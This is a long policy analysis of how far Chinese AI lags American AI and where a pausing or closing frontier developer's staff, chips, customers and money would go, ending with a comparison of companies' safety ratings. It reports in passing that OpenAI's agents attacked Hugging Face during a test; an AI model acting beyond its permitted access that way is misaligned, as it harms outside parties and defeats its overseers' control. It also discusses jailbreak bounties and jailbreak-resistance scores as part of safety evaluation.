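Developers also know the public benchmarks in advance. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through other companies' servers, and a badly configured server makes a model look worse than it is.

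None of these methods covers models that a company keeps in-house. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, noted in a December 2026 analysis that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their most capable models for months, whereas Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The analysis therefore adds two months to the American lead. Benchmarks also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, a 2025 ChinaTalk essay, the researcher Lennart Heim argued that limits on chip sales hurt a country's whole AI industry more than they hurt any single training run. China could therefore match America's best model and still have far less AI in use.

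### The estimates of 2026

Several of the latest estimates compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a general lag and a separate one for cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting security flaws. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* covers tests by its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a figure for all Chinese models.

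| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Leading Chinese open-weight models and closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
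| 80,000 Hours, December 2026 | Best Chinese and American models | 6.5 months |

The British and American testers disagreed about DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the two Chinese models in the British comparison, which put the lag at no more than seven months. For most of 2025, the British institute had estimated six to ten months, so it saw the gap closing, while CAISI saw it widening. The Decoder noted that CAISI probably has its own political agenda and that the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady gap. Open-weight models are becoming a worse guide to China's progress, since Anthropic says Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models to themselves.

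The gap seems to have grown since the summer. An Associated Press report in La Nación, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, said that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but ninth by September, after new releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the best Chinese model at 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. Tom's Hardware said the lag could reach nine months because Washington had tightened its rules on renting American chips to Chinese companies abroad and American developers had made distillation harder. But Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests in a way that was slightly less favourable to Chinese models.

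Leads between American companies are shorter and change hands more often. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have each, at their best, come within about a month of the trend on Epoch's index or passed it. Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, but its successor, Fable 5.2, had replaced it by late November, so a company can keep a lead only by continuing to release new models. In November, OpenAI, Google and Meta all ranked between Anthropic and the best Chinese company. If Anthropic had stopped then, another American company would have taken the lead, probably within weeks or a few months.

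### How far ahead chips should put America

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months may be possible if Washington closes loopholes in its chip controls and stops distillation. Amodei's limit assumes China would keep its speed while America slowed. ChinaTalk tested this assumption with an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

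1. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, or compute, as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this advantage should put America about 13 months ahead.
3. Distillation wins back about 6.5 of those months. The institute based this figure on scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments in training small models on the outputs of its R1 model.
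4. That leaves a lag of about 6.5 months, which agrees with the measured one.

Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one, so the lead grows with the logarithm of the ratio. Sixteen is four doublings, which makes each doubling worth about 3.25 months:

lead from compute alone ≈ 3.25 months × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute).

This is why 80,000 Hours could say that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as quadrupling their chips would. A fourfold increase is two doublings, or 6.5 months.

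Estimates of the compute ratio differ. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cited a forecast, also by the Institute for Progress, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped, but about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cited a study that estimated the advantage at about 11 times under stricter controls. A Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security estimated that the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of a little over five.

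| American compute advantage | Lead from compute alone |
|---|---|
| 31 times | 16 months |
| 16 times | 13 months |
| 11 times | 11 months |
| 5.3 times | 8 months |
| 2 times | 3 months |

If the true ratio is about five, compute explains nearly all of the measured lag, leaving little for copying to explain. But the Federal Reserve's figures cover whole countries, while the Institute for Progress compared the leading companies, which train the frontier models. It is also uncertain how many months of lead a given compute advantage provides. Alexander thought a tenfold advantage was worth one to two years, while the institute's scaling implies about 11 months. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project expected a lag of only three to six months even with a fivefold American advantage, and pointed out that both countries divide their chips among many companies and other uses.

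### Why a follower slows down with the leader

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting" to "distillation". A cyclist who rides close behind another meets less wind and can keep up with much less effort, but loses that advantage if the rider in front slows. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* makes a similar comparison to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the speedboat but never overtakes it.

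Distillation lets followers avoid an expensive part of training that American companies have already paid for. These companies now use more than half of their compute for techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out solutions and learns from which ones succeed. A follower can train on the successful solutions instead. In one study described by Hindustan Times, a small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. Anthropic says that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

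Followers also save money by waiting. American developers pay a premium for new training data and for simulated environments where models practise tasks. Months later, the sellers offer the same material more widely and at a much lower price. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* attributes much of the Chinese lag to this late access rather than to weaker research.

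Followers also learn from the leader which research is worth doing. A source told AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT in 2022. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. One reported reason was that copying Claude could at best help ByteDance keep closing the gap and would make it hard to get ahead.

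The institute's figures give a rough range for how long China would need to catch up if American companies stopped completely. China's best models are where America's were about 6.5 months ago. If they improved as fast as America's did over those months, they would catch up in 6.5 months, but they would probably improve more slowly without newer American models to copy. If China had worked alone all along, it would be about 13 months behind, so 13 months is roughly the longest it should need, provided that its compute keeps growing as fast as America's did. Gan's model of a follower that learns from the leader gave about 12 months for a six-month lag, near the top of this range.

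The same reasoning applies to a partial slowdown. Suppose America is nine months ahead, counting the two months for in-house models, and slows down for a year. The table shows its lead at the end of that year, in months of progress at today's American speed.

| What American companies do for a year | China keeps full speed | China falls to three quarters | China falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at half speed | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
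| Stop completely | China leads by 3 months | level | 3 months |

In these examples, China overtakes only if America stops completely and China hardly slows. America could therefore slow by more than its lead and still stay ahead, contrary to Amodei's limit. But nobody has measured how much China would slow. mtslive's *America First* argued that if Chinese progress follows American progress, a slowdown in America alone might slow both countries, with no treaty needed. It called this speculation and asked for a measure of how much of each new foreign model derives from American ones.

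The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* cites the steadiness of the lag as evidence of copying, arguing that independent research wouldn't produce so regular a pattern. This isn't a strong argument, because a country with a constant share of the leader's compute would also lag by a constant number of months, even if it copied nothing.

### What China could do without American models to copy

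Some specialists think people exaggerate the importance of distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepted that frontier models' outputs give a new model a good start at reasoning, but denied that copying is the main source of Chinese progress or that cutting it off would slow that progress substantially. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined what three Chinese companies had used Claude for, according to Anthropic, and found the likely benefits very mixed.

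Some companies may also depend on copying more than others. According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, independent companies copy because they lack good data, while laboratories inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business. It noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the large companies copying. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba, one of the largest, of exchanging 151 million messages with Claude in three months. Still, if ByteDance obeys Zhang's ban, it could continue at nearly its old speed during an American pause.

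China's own chips threaten the American lead more slowly. Anthropic cited an analysis which found that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China can't buy the most advanced chip-making machines and can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. 80,000 Hours reported that only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year used Chinese memory, and that American chips will supply about two thirds of China's AI compute by the end of next year. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but Qian argued that electricity is of little use without chips. Alexander expected China to solve its chip shortage in the 2030s. The American advantage might be gone by then, so it might not last through the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks it would take to make AI very safe.

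Better methods could make up for a shortage of chips sooner. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho saw no reason to expect companies with little compute to find such methods faster than companies with a lot. Richer companies can run more experiments and offer higher pay, and most of the notable advances, such as reasoning models, came from them. But matching what someone else has already done is easier than going further. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimated that the cost of reaching a score others have already reached falls by as much as 60-fold a year, and by 16-fold or more in some of its calculations.

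These rates would make a large difference to a leader that paused. A country with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a year if costs fell 16-fold annually, and in about eight months if they fell 60-fold. If they fell threefold, which a critic of the post considered too low, it would need two and a half years. The faster rates include gains from distilling newer models, and a pause would stop the supply of those models. The critic also thought the faster rates overstated real progress, since they measure only the cost of doing well on benchmarks. But if even half of the faster estimates held during a pause, the upper limit of 13 months would be too high.

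Theft differs from copying because the thief gets the finished model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, listed industrial espionage as one of three Chinese routes around the compute gap, along with distillation and acquiring more chips. A stolen model would close most of the gap at once. But spies can't steal a model that nobody has trained, so a real slowdown in training also limits what they can take.

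Coding models are harder to protect from copying than others. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that Chinese companies harvest by 90 to 99%, and OpenAI says its testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. Neither claim has been independently confirmed. Hiding the reasoning helps most when a copier can learn little from the answer, as with a mathematics problem whose answer is a single number. But when Claude writes software, the developer sees every file it edits and every test it runs. ChinaTalk pointed out that a follower can record these actions, keep the ones that pass the tests and let its own model practise from there. Of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Chinese companies in February, about 13 million came from a MiniMax campaign focused on this kind of coding.

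ChinaTalk thought China was closest to America in coding, and Kimi K3 reached the top of one popular coding leaderboard on its release. But Gradient Flow judged the American lead in coding agents to be large and not closing. This disagreement matters more than it would for other skills, because AI research is mostly software work. A Chinese company with a good enough coding model could use it to speed up its own research, and would then depend less on American progress. A pause that began after that point would slow China less than the figures above suggest.

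American companies also have limited power to stop copying. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concluded that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. If the defences do work, America's lead should grow before any pause, but the Chinese companies that remain competitive will be the ones that learned to build models on their own. Hindustan Times suggested that American companies might therefore regret cutting off their rivals.

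### Slower training and later release

ChinaTalk distinguished two ways America might hold back, which affect followers differently. Limits on training would leave companies with less compute for research or stop them from using AI to automate it, and the frontier itself would move more slowly. By the institute's scaling, halving American companies' compute would cut their 16-fold advantage to eightfold and their lead before distillation from 13 months to about 10. Cutting their compute by three quarters would reduce the lead to 6.5 months.

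If distillation always closes half of the gap, America would still be about three months ahead after losing three quarters of its compute, but if it closes 6.5 months regardless of the gap's size, the lead would disappear. Distillation should help less as the follower gets closer, since there is less left to copy, so the first reading of the estimate is probably nearer the truth. ChinaTalk itself expected limits of this kind to remove a chunk of America's lead but not all of it.

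If companies keep building but hold each new model back for longer while they test it, followers get access to it later. Suppose American companies held their models for six months longer than they do now. If Chinese progress depended entirely on released models, Chinese companies would stay seven months behind the public frontier and fall from nine to 15 months behind the private one. If it didn't depend on American models at all, they would stay nine months behind the private frontier and be only one month behind the public one. In that second case, China would look almost level in public rankings, although America's true lead hadn't changed.

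ChinaTalk therefore thought that release delays would probably sustain the American lead and might widen it. But delays do less to reduce the danger from the developer's own systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and as soon as a new model works, a company's staff can use it to build the next one, even before its release. An unreleased model can also leak or be stolen, as Christiano warned. Delays mainly protect the public from misuse and give testers longer with each model. They don't give alignment researchers more time before a more capable system exists, and Amodei wanted to slow down to gain that time.

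## Where the staff, chips, money and customers would go

If an American developer stopped, Chinese companies would lose something to copy, but other American developers might gain, because they recruit the same people, buy chips from the same makers and sell to the same customers. How much reached them, and how soon, would depend on the resource and on whether the company closed, stopped training new models or only moved people to other work.

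### Staff who join a rival

Zeki Data, a British firm, tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. Using its data, Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported that of those who left DeepMind in the year to August, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These three competitors hired 60% of those who left, and many of the others also stayed in the field. Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left in August with three well-known colleagues to found a start-up. David Silver, who worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded another and raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round.

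These people chose to leave, and many probably had an offer already. If a company closed, everyone would leave at once, including some people rivals wouldn't want and some who wouldn't want to work for a rival. But OpenAI's research and engineering staff has been growing by roughly 97% a year and Anthropic's by 152%, so either could absorb a large part of a competitor's staff within months.

It is harder to say where Anthropic's staff would go, because so few have left. In 2025 it hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which has data on more than 650 million professionals, found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. For DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1, as Fortune (2025) reported. On these figures, Anthropic would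 gain more people from OpenAI's closure than OpenAI would from Anthropic's. The figures may partly reflect how fast Anthropic was growing and how much its staff expected their shares to be worth.

When a rival hires someone, it gains only the difference between that person and whoever it would have hired instead. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, ranked the companies that Anthropic recruits from most. Google and Meta came first, followed by the payments company Stripe, Microsoft, Amazon and the data company Databricks. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the other's list. A developer that hired people from a competitor that closed might therefore hire fewer from Stripe. Beginners are even easier to replace. Large technology companies hire 65% fewer new graduates than in 2019, according to a later SignalFire report described in IT Brew's *‘AI code apocalypse’ hasn’t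 hit engineers as hard*.

The few people who know how to train a frontier model are different, as the cost of hiring them shows. In the summer of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. Amodei refused to match the offers, saying it would be unfair to equally good engineers Meta hadn't approached, and said his employees were staying anyway. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reported that OpenAI paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million.

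These people also know their employers' secrets. DeepMind now holds back some sensitive papers for six months so that competitors can't benefit from them, but a researcher who moves to a competitor already knows the results. A rival may need to hire only a handful of these researchers to learn how a model was trained, so it can gain almost all the know-how even when most of the staff go elsewhere. Non-compete agreements only delay this.

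If every American developer stopped, staff who wanted to keep building frontier models would have to go abroad. The share of top AI researchers working in China has already risen, from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, according to a Carnegie study summarised in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* warned that American policy was pushing Chinese researchers out. A national pause might speed up the shift to China, unless companies kept their staff by giving them other work.

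### People who left over safety

No one seems to have published a count of how many people who quit frontier developers over safety joined a rival, went into safety work or left AI. Zeki and SignalFire record where people work, not why they left. Individual cases vary. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on aligning superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024, publicly criticised the company's priorities and joined Anthropic the same month. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and now forecasts AI progress. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, as Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reported. But well-known cases probably exaggerate how many leavers become campaigners or independent researchers, because people who move quietly to another company don't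 make the news.

The most important case is Anthropic. In 2020 and 2021, Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, and a group of colleagues left and founded Anthropic after disagreements over OpenAI's direction, including over safety. Several of them had worked on OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI replaced them and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023, about two years after its founding.

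The work Anthropic's founders had done at OpenAI continued there after they left, and similar work began at Anthropic, so the replacement share was above 100%. Amodei argues that the whole industry is safer as a result, but the departures didn't reduce the number of companies building frontier models. Someone who resigns to slow AI down therefore has reason to care where their colleagues go next. A researcher who moves to a university or a government testing body takes some skill out of the race to build frontier models, while one who starts a careful competitor adds another company to it.

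### Chips and the power to run them

When chips are scarce, a company that buys fewer leaves more for everyone else. AI chips need fast memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins the memory to the processor, and few companies can supply either. Data centres also need electricity. AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside* lists grid connections, energy and cooling among the things that nobody can build within eighteen months. If a developer gave up a data centre that already had power, another company would therefore rent it quickly.

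If a large buyer of chips left the market, prices should fall and the remaining buyers should get more. American companies worried about the reverse when Washington decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. ChinaTalk's podcast *EMERGENCY POD* argued that American developers would face a powerful new competitor for limited manufacturing capacity, which would drive up prices.

How much more depends on how chip makers respond. Suppose that for each dollar the price falls, other buyers take *d* more chips and makers produce *s* fewer. The price falls until these two changes together equal the number of chips the departing company gave up, so

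share that others take = d ÷ (d + s).

In the short run, makers hardly cut production because the factories and power plants already exist, so *s* is close to zero and others take almost everything. Over several years, makers can build fewer factories. If *s* grew as large as *d*, half of the chips would go to others and half would never be made.

The Institute for Progress estimates that each doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months of progress, which gives a rough idea of how much rivals would gain from a closed developer's chips. Suppose three American developers have equal compute and one closes. If the other two split all its chips equally, each has 1.5 times as much compute as before. That is worth 3.25 × log₂(1.5), or about 1.9 months, if they keep dividing their compute between research and customers as before. If the closed company had been a month ahead, the frontier would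 eventually be almost a month further on than if it had not closed. If only half its chips reached the others, their gain of about one month would cancel the loss of its lead.

This invented example leaves out what the rivals had been learning from the company that closed. Leases also take time to change hands, and software written for one kind of chip needs work before it runs well on another. But the example shows that closing a company could speed up work on the most advanced models even with fewer companies building them, which would offset some of the benefit Gan found in having two racers instead of three.

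A developer that pauses can keep its chips from rivals and use them for alignment research, or to run existing models for more customers, who might otherwise pay a competitor. In Gan's model, safety research reduced the risk much more than serving customers did. But only customers bring in money to pay for the chips, so a company with no outside funding would probably have to do some of both.

### How easily customers switch

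Some customers switch models easily. OpenRouter is a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models, and its usage figures show which ones they choose. In April 2026, four of its six most-used models were Chinese, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. By July, Chinese open-weight models held the first six places and seven of the top ten. AI Proem attributed this to price rather than capability. But OpenRouter's users have already set themselves up to switch, so they may not be typical.

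Large organisations have contracts, security checks and software built around one model, which should slow a switch to another, but they can still move quickly if they have a second supplier ready. Hale (2026), in *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude*, reported that the two companies, which both develop their own models, wanted to rely less on other firms' AI. When the US government cancelled its contracts with Anthropic in a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude, OpenAI signed its own deal within hours, according to ETV Bharat's *Google And OpenAI Employees Back Anthropic In Pentagon Blacklist Legal Battle* (2026). If Anthropic closed, most of its American business customers would probably be using another American model within weeks.

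People who fear China's rise worry that customers would move to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk argued that American companies would lose money by slowing down, but that the lost revenue "wouldn't necessarily flow to the Chinese labs". Some of that revenue depends on things only a better model can do, so nobody can earn it until somebody builds one. Chinese companies also earn and invest less. According to 80,000 Hours, the six leading ones together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese companies are short of chips too, so they couldn't quickly take on millions of new users.

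Open-weight models partly get round this limit, because an American company can download a Chinese model and run it on American chips. That company collects the fees, so Chinese models could gain many users from an American pause while their developers earn little or nothing.

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) took the threat more seriously, arguing that cheap Chinese models could take over much of the rest of the world's market if Western companies retreated to expensive products and government contracts. That scenario assumed a financial crash, and a developer's decision to stop training new models wouldn't force it to raise prices or leave any country. But small companies can gain a lot from a small share of a large rival's customers. If Anthropic earned half of what it and OpenAI earn together, and a tenth of its revenue went to the six Chinese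 companies, those companies' revenue would rise by 50%. Lower Chinese prices would reduce that figure, since customers would pay less for the same work.

### Investors' money

Money that a developer has already raised doesn't automatically pass to its rivals. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November, according to UA.News, and it would keep that money during a pause. If Anthropic closed, shareholders could take what remained and buy shares in Google or Meta. Buying existing shares from other investors would give those companies no new money directly, though a higher share price would make it cheaper for them to raise more.

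A large developer's exit might also frighten investors away from the whole industry. AI Proem pointed out that the biggest technology companies' spending was heading towards a trillion dollars, that they were borrowing most of it, and that the plans depended on a few AI developers as customers. If one of those customers disappeared, lenders might refuse to pay for the next data centres, leaving its rivals with less compute than they had expected. Money could be the resource with the lowest replacement share, or even a negative one. Nobody has tested this, and investors might just as well decide that the remaining companies had better prospects with one fewer competitor.

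### What each form of withdrawal hands over

The table compares four ways of holding back. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence about each resource, since nobody has measured the effects of a frontier developer's withdrawal.

| What the developer does | Staff | Chips | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes down | Most could join rivals within months | Rivals get almost all of them at first | Nearly all switch, many within weeks |
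| Stops training new models but keeps selling old ones | Some capabilities researchers leave | Stay, while sales can pay for them | Leave gradually as rivals release better models |
| Postpones one large training run | Few leave | Stay | Few leave if the delay is short |
| Moves some staff to safety work but keeps training | Few leave | Stay | Few leave |

Anthropic's slowdown combines the last two rows. By its own account, it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mainly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining (the first large training stage) and inference (running finished models). Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it is moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Its smaller research projects will make up part of the six weeks it has given up. Amodei called six weeks substantial,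 because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

Anthropic also promised to try a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time it won't use the model for research on making the next one more capable, although staff may use it for safety and security work once they judge it safe to use internally. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Neither delay frees staff or chips for rivals, who gain only time. Anthropic says it has also fixed more than 18,000 security flaws and now trains its most sensitive models on isolated computers. If those measures work, rivals and spies may learn less from Anthropic during the slowdown than before.

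In a longer pause, the company would find it harder to keep its staff, chips and customers. Irving's plan to keep capabilities staff and give them other work depends on their wanting to stay. Current and former employees of DeepMind told Nolan that people had recently left DeepMind partly because of low morale and the appeal of competitors' shares. Customers would gradually leave as other models improved. With less revenue, the company could no longer afford all its chips, and as its shares fell, its staff would have more reason to accept outside offers. A pause of many months could eventually release much of what a closure would release at once.

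The order in which a company gives things up could therefore matter. A company that had decided to leave the frontier for good would help its rivals less if it kept its data-centre leases for a few years, until chip makers had adjusted to lower demand. But its shareholders would have to pay for chips that earned little or nothing, which the board would find hard to defend to them.

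## How carefully the likely replacements work

If Anthropic closed, its staff, chips and American customers would mostly go to other American developers. So the claim that a replacement would be worse is mainly about OpenAI, Google and Meta, and only partly about xAI or companies in China. Outside experts have compared how carefully these companies work, but they had to rely heavily on what the companies publish.

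### Ratings of the companies

The widest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks, published in July. Seven experts on AI and its governance graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. The indicators include tests for dangerous capabilities, outside review and protection for whistleblowers. Scores run from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

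| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Model's score on safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | D+ | 0.96 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | 0.97 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | 0.87 |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | F | not available |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | 0.81 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | 0.98 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | 0.80 |
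| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | 0.67 |

A safety framework is a company's written policy for finding, measuring and limiting catastrophic risks. Existential safety means preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The last column shows scores out of 1 on HELM Safety, a set of tests from Stanford University.

No company got better than a C+ overall. Anthropic leads OpenAI by less than half a grade point, and the two got the same grade for existential safety, the area that matters most to people who fear a catastrophe. The institute also reported concern about "safety-washing", in which companies market their products as safer than the alternatives even though they differ only marginally on the largest risks.

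The Chinese companies did badly, but so did some Western ones. Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than xAI, and DeepSeek scored higher than France's Mistral. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all release open-weight models, scored below 0.9. The institute thought the Chinese grades mostly reflected China's regulations rather than the companies' own efforts. Regulation can also make a company careful, but the binding national rules the institute listed under current harms cover privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content, and would do little to keep a powerful model under control.

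In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a research organisation, assessed only the written policies of twelve companies. They scored them on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. None of the twelve is Chinese. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework but hadn't done so, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had made no such promise.

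Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead in both ratings, but the ratings aren't fully independent. The institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence for its grades on safety frameworks, though its own panel did the grading.

### What the ratings leave out

The Future of Life Institute sent every company a survey, and only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. It admits that it can't easily distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are true. It couldn't grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely reveal this. Companies also gain marks for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which means taking one side in the debate about pausing.

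Stelling and colleagues gave companies credit for describing a process, even if the process didn't work or the company didn't follow it. For example, xAI had promised to share its test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. A draft of xAI's framework set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version came out a month after the model and omitted the thresholds. The scoring can also be too harsh, since a company that does good work but writes little about it gets a low score.

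High grades didn't prevent accidents either. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, and in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of the company's own tests. This doesn't prove the ranking wrong, because a company that runs more tests has more chances for one to go wrong. But the panel had already noticed a relevant weakness. OpenAI said outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after staff had been using it widely for some time, so the company was exposed to the model's dangers before the outside testers reported on them.

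The panel found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. None had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people to cause harm. The companies differ more clearly in simpler matters, such as whether they pay outsiders to find ways round a model's safeguards. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new method that works on every question, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that defeats its protections against biological misuse. xAI pays for reports of ordinary security flaws but not of problems with its models' behaviour. The institute found no public programme of this kind at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral.

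### Tests of the models themselves

Test results depend less on what companies choose to write, and they rank the companies differently. Alibaba's model had the highest average on Stanford's tests, 0.98, although the company got a D- overall. One test measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI and Alibaba scored 0.99 on it, Anthropic 0.94, xAI 0.91, Google 0.87, Z.ai 0.80, DeepSeek 0.68 and Mistral 0.47. On this evidence, customers would lose no protection against harmful answers by switching from Claude to Alibaba's model, but would lose a lot by switching to DeepSeek or Mistral.

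Google's average of 0.87 is correct only if it excludes its model's score of zero on a test of social bias. The test accepts only exact matches, so the model probably gave its answers in a form that the test didn't recognise. Good results also don't guarantee good conduct. xAI had the same average as Google, but the reviewers failed it on current harms, partly because of reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors.

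Tests of this kind are least informative about open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing. They also cover only a model's answers to users, and a developer whose model refuses every harmful request could still lose control of a more capable one.

### Who can say that others would be worse

The scores allow a rough check of the claim. Suppose that Anthropic closed and that OpenAI did half of its work, Google 30% and Meta 20%. The average score of the companies doing that work would be

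0.5 × 2.28 + 0.3 × 2.01 + 0.2 × 1.32 ≈ 2.0,

which is a C instead of Anthropic's C+. If xAI did all of it, the score would be 0.65.

OpenAI is in a weaker position to make the claim. If it closed and its work went equally to Anthropic and Google, their average score would be about 2.3, slightly higher than OpenAI's own. That split is plausible for staff at least, since engineers have been far more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. xAI could make the claim only if its replacement were DeepSeek or Mistral. Only the top company on any one ranking can say that all its rivals are worse, yet companies and officials throughout the industry use the argument.

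Even for Anthropic, the scores don't show that leaving would do harm. They aren't probabilities of disaster, and nobody knows how much extra danger half a grade point represents. They also measure only how careful rivals are now, while Anthropic is competing with them, but the result in the worked example at the start depended on how rivals reacted to the exit.

The ratings are also a poor guide to rivals' aims, which worry Bessent more than their safeguards do. The institute does grade military work, and it found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all abandoned earlier bans on it. American officials accuse leading Chinese companies of military ties, which Alibaba and Z.ai deny.

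### Rules that loosen when rivals are careless

Several developers' safety rules depend partly on what their rivals do. The best known is OpenAI's 2025 rule, which lets the company loosen its precautions if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar precautions. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers said that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had retreated from its own. They thought all the developers now allowed themselves to apply their rules less strictly when competitors don't have similar ones. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that the companies' standards could weaken together over time.

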